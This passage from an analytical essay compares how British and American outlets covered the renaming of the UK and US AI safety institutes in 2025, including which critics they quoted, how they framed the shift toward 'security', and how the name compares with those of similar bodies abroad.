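Nine of the eleven British stories mention that Britain had refused to sign the Paris declaration that week. A tenth, from Axios, quotes Vance's speech at the summit instead. The eleventh, from Silicon Republic, mentions neither and is one of the stories that offer no judgement on the change.

The UK government had encouraged reporters to connect the renaming with the summit, since its press release placed one "just days after" the other. Meyer drew the strongest conclusion, writing that the new mission appeared to be part of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with Trump. Computer Weekly reported the refusal to sign but drew no conclusion from it.

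Transformer is a better counterexample. It told readers to see the new name mainly as an attempt to "suck up to Trump", which is blunter than anything in Fortune. Yet it said Britain was refocusing on catastrophic and existential risks, not turning away from them. It argued that combining bias and catastrophe under "AI safety" had made both harder to act on, because Republicans would block a whole package over the one part they disliked. Dropping bias and calling the remaining work "security" might protect that work.

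The Stack and Transformer therefore largely agreed about the motive for the new name but disagreed about what it meant for the British institute's work. A minister's motive may explain the name change, but it doesn't show which tests will stop. Transformer was speculating about what ministers were thinking, but its guess about catastrophic risks fits what the institute did afterwards better than The Stack's does.

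The same newsletter, Transformer, made a good guess about Washington, again by looking beyond the political mood. The US centre had just chosen Scale AI as its first authorised outside evaluator, and Michael Kratsios, who was helping to write Trump's AI policy, was a former Scale executive. Transformer doubted that Scale would have signed if it thought Trump was about to dismantle the centre, and called the deal "very bullish" for the centre's future. Less than a week later, Axios reported that the centre was about to be gutted, but Transformer's guess turned out to be closer.

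In June, NBC News gave background on the American change, including the Stargate investment project and Trump's remark that the Chinese app DeepSeek should be a "wake-up call". An automated-sounding summary on the aggregator Ground News then presented the remark as Trump's comment on the renaming and didn't explain what "the app" was.

### Who supplied the judgement

Twelve of the seventeen stories quote nobody outside the two governments and Anthropic. Birtwistle appears in three of the British stories, and Dudfield in one of them. They clearly shaped the Press Association's report, since The Independent's headline uses Birtwistle's phrase "deeply concerned".

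The harshest British stories reached their verdicts without relying on critics. The Stack and Computing quoted none, and Meyer's story ran overnight, before Fortune added Birtwistle's comments, so its verdict can't have come from him. Reporters may have drawn on one another. Computing ended by saying the message seemed to be that safety could not be "considered at the expense of progress". TechCrunch's report, dated 13 February, has the same phrase and also introduces it as what the message "seems to be", so Computing probably borrowed it.

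The critics who did appear influenced which risks readers heard about. Birtwistle and Dudfield talked about bias, training data and wider effects on society. No outside critic in the British stories talked about loss of control, so nobody in them asked whether Meyer's guess was right.

People at security companies gave a different picture. Dane Sherrets of HackerOne told Axios that some safety work in Britain, such as preventing AI-made child sexual abuse material, appeared to be continuing. Chris Sestito, the head of HiddenLayer, worried that people would come to see AI safety as a censorship issue, as they had with social media, although it also includes keeping nuclear secrets out of models. Lutnick's complaint of "censorship" three months later supported this concern. But Sestito also doubted that the new names would change much, since everything done so far had been "largely ineffective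 anyway". Neither man sounded alarmed, possibly because their companies sell security.

SC UK's commentary *More Than a Name* also asked security vendors about the change, and they were mostly pleased. Suzanne Button of the software company Elastic welcomed it as a response to "tangible, immediate risks", citing the spread of misinformation as one example of what AI was already doing. Other reporters thought the institute had just dropped that subject. A government spokesperson told SC UK that the institute's mandate was "now crystal clear".

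Tech Brew quoted safety and governance groups, some of which made their case in terms the Trump administration might accept. Daniel Colson of the AI Policy Institute mentioned a "strategic advantage over China" alongside preventing catastrophes. Manoj Saxena, whose Responsible AI Institute advises companies, saw "a clear move away from regulatory oversight". The institute announced that week that it was moving away from policy advocacy.

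### The government press

Outlets that specialise in government tended to report more continuity. In June 2025 Nextgov, MeriTalk and FedScoop all stressed the testing that would continue, and CDO Magazine put the word "continue" in its subheading. In Britain, Public Sector Executive's *Measures unveiled to make AI safer* treated the change from "safety" to "security" as an improvement in safety, and Government Technology's *New vision set out for AI Security Institute* was nearly as positive.

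It isn't clear that specialist knowledge was the reason. Government Technology and Computer Weekly, which covers the technology industry, both followed the press release almost word for word. A reporter who copies an official announcement will usually repeat whatever continuity the officials claim. Nextgov did more work, reporting that Elizabeth Kelly, the US centre's first director, had described the centre's purpose in March 2024 as reducing the risks of models, with a focus on watermarks for AI-generated content. That gave readers at least one earlier priority to compare with the new list.

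NIST officials were also describing the change more calmly than Lutnick. A slide that NIST prepared for its advisory committee that June announces the reform and says the centre would be the main contact for industry and stay within NIST, but doesn't mention censorship or foreign regulation. Reporters who regularly deal with such officials would have had good reason to expect continuity.

There are exceptions in both countries. UKAuthority gave more space to a critic than most general technology sites did. ExecutiveGov, which covers federal agencies and contracting, emphasised the new purpose. Smith (2025) wrote in *Commerce Dept to Reorganize AI Safety Institute to Advance AI Development* that the rebrand was meant to address "hindrances" to developing AI. The explanation fits the American coverage better than the British, but only two of the American stories in the table come from specialists.

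### Why the two countries' coverage differed

The British government had said that its institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which gave reporters a specific loss to describe and the Ada Lovelace Institute something specific to object to. Coverage repeated this point even when the minister directly contradicted it. In a video report by Brooksl for the broadcaster ITN, Kyle plainly presented the change as a relabelling, saying he was changing the name to be "honest with the public about the work we're actually doing". The video's caption nonetheless says that the institute will focus on national security "rather than bias and free speech".

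Changes to the institute's website were also evidence for a narrowing. Politico had compared versions of the site, and the passage that Transformer reprinted lists changes beyond the switch from "societal impacts" to "societal resilience". References to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" had gone, and one reason for evaluating models had changed from "public accountability" to keeping the public "safe and secure". These deletions concern the same kinds of harm as the sentence on bias, so they support the narrowing reading better than any headline does. Of the seventeen stories, only Tech Brew's mentions the deletions, and it doesn't say what they were.

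The aggregator page Improve the News' *UK* reduced the British argument to two opposing narratives. In one, the change was a logical step for an institute that had always cared about security. In the other, Britain had set aside concerns about bias to appease the United States. This is a fair summary of what most outlets printed, but it omits loss of control and Transformer's view that a government could appease Trump and still take catastrophic risks more seriously.

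Lutnick's statement attacked regulation but named no risk that the centre would stop studying, so reporters had to compare it with an older document to find out what had been dropped. Among the American stories in the table, Robertson's came closest to doing this. She recalled draft guidelines from early 2025 that covered biological weapons but also more common harms, such as child sexual abuse material, and she described a shift from "overall safety" to national security. British ministers had just made child sexual abuse material one of their main examples of a security risk, so work on it could look like safety work at risk in Washington and new security work in Britain.

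None of the four American stories quotes an outside critic, perhaps because there was less to object to without a named exclusion. The timing probably mattered too. In February, reporters had expected the US centre to lose most of its staff, so by June a new name with a long list of familiar duties looked like survival. Britain's institute had faced no such threat, so any change there was more likely to look like a loss.

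Early interpretations of the name change affected later coverage. When Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements in May 2026, Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a "sharp change" from innovation "without guardrails". The White House's tone had changed, but a year earlier Axios had reported that a draft announcement gave the renamed centre "largely the same responsibilities", including testing. The change looks much sharper to readers who think testing had stopped.

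### Institutes that never needed the word

None of the seventeen stories mentions the institutes in Japan or Canada, which also had "safety" in their names when the British and American bodies still did. An unchanged name is not very newsworthy, but a comparison with other countries would have been useful because several governments had set up similar bodies without using the word "safety" at all.

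In October 2024 Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with a safety institute or something like one. The European Union had an AI Office, Singapore a Digital Trust Centre and France an AI Evaluation Center. The researchers included these bodies partly because they had similar purposes and partly because some governments described their own as safety institutes despite their official names. They noted that the names of environmental ministries also vary, with a "protection agency" in the United States and a ministry for the "ecological transition" in France.

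They also thought that France's "Action" summit might lead to a second wave of institutes that gave more weight to innovation or the benefits of AI alongside safety. They suggested that this model could appeal particularly to developing countries.

The institutes' international network, which governments agreed in Seoul to create, reportedly dropped "safety" from its name in December 2025. It is probably the network with "measurement" in its name that Wendy Hall mentioned in New Delhi two months later. The old name never fitted all the members. Araujo and colleagues expected the European AI Office and Singapore's Digital Trust Centre to attend the network's first meeting, and neither was called a safety institute.
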